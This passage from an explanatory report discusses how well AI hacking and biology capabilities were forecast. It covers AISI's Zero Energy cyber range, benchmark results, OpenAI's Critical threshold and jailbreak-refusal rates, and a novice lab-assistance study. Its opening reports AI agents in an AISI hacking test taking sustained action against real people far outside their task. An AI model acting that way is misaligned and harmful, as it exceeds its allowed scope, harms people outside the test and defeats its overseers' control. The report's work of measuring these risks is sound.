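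In August, AISI disclosed a similar problem, in which agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its most dangerous hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most of its testing only around the start of October. The public record is thinner for those weeks, and a lack of results is not evidence that abilities stopped improving.

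### A forecast that failed

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was a clearer test of whether AI capabilities could be predicted. AISI spent five months building it, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

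Unlike Epoch AI's argument about Hugging Face, this was a specific prediction made in advance by people with unusually good access to the models. It may not have been far off. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* quotes the British AI minister as saying that the test was originally expected to last until next year. But even an error of a few months matters to anyone planning to use that time to strengthen a network.

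A mistake in the setup also made the test easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started from a better position in the network than they should have, and no human defenders were watching. AISI's prediction might have held on the range it meant to build. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum because both models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

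The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks less abrupt on tests with a range of difficulties. The security company Irregular ran both models on two such collections of tests and reports the success rates in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench, whole attacks | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
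| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol in most of these tests, but Zero Energy was the only one where the result went from complete failure to complete success. A single range is especially likely to show such a jump, because its difficulty may fall between the abilities of two successive models. The Zero Energy results therefore do not show that Sol was incapable of hacking or that Astra could attack anything.

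The ability also predated its announcement. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested GPT-6 Astra by early September, so the model could probably solve Zero Energy for about three months before anyone outside AISI and OpenAI heard that it could.

### Company thresholds and real attacks

Under its safety rules, OpenAI uses this kind of gradual evidence to decide which level of hacking capability a model has reached. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models at or below the High level. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

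Before Astra's release, OpenAI said the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It later concluded, in a statement quoted by OODAloop, that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. OpenAI acted on the possibility before it was sure. It applied the label once the evidence was convincing, and the model may have become capable earlier.

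The safeguards required at this level meant that what the public could do with the model grew less than its ability did. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards of this kind are less useful once a similar ability reaches open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That lag is roughly how long defenders have between the first restricted model with an ability and the first unrestricted one. Epoch AI cautions that the estimate may not apply to Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, because they broke with the earlier trend.

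The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from help with a fraudulent email to an attack run entirely by a model, so it is unclear from these cases which ability caused the damage or how long it had existed.

The tests also do not show how often an attack by a model would succeed in the real world. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to prepare, and noted that the simulated network may have been more secure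 than many real ones.

### Biology as a contrast

Forecasters tended to underestimate AI's hacking abilities, but they overestimated how much AI would help beginners with dangerous laboratory work in the largest experiment on that question.

On AISI's written biology questions, the best models had come to score far higher than people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38%, though AISI stressed that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use language models and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the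 participants worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had expected 27% and 12%.

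So few people succeeded that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight disadvantage) to 2.62 (a substantial gain).

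As with the 32-step attack, the results for partial progress differed from those for complete success. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish in the time available.

The participants' difficulties help explain why the models were less useful than their test scores suggested. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

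By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The two findings are compatible, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out by hand. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and caution against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

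### The missing link to loss

None of this evidence directly tests whether danger rises smoothly as loss falls smoothly. AISI and Epoch AI plot hacking ability against a model's release date, not against its loss or training compute. A model can be far above the trend over time for several reasons, which have different implications for forecasting.

The loss itself may have fallen unusually fast. OpenAI has said that its progress in reducing loss accelerated in 2026. If the same was true at Anthropic, Mythos Preview might be seven months ahead of schedule and still have exactly the abilities one would expect from its loss. In that case, a forecaster who knew the loss could have predicted its hacking ability fairly well.

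Alternatively, the loss may have fallen at its usual rate while later training, such as reinforcement learning on programming and security tasks, improved the models' hacking. In that case even a smooth loss curve would not have predicted the improvement. Larger token budgets during testing could produce a similar pattern.

The losses OpenAI published in November don't cover Mythos Preview, so researchers can't use them to choose between these explanations. To begin answering Gwern's question about the loss at which a model could hack computers, outside researchers would need the losses of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same public text. They would also need an account of how each developer trained its model after pretraining, and hacking tests that none of the four models can complete every time.
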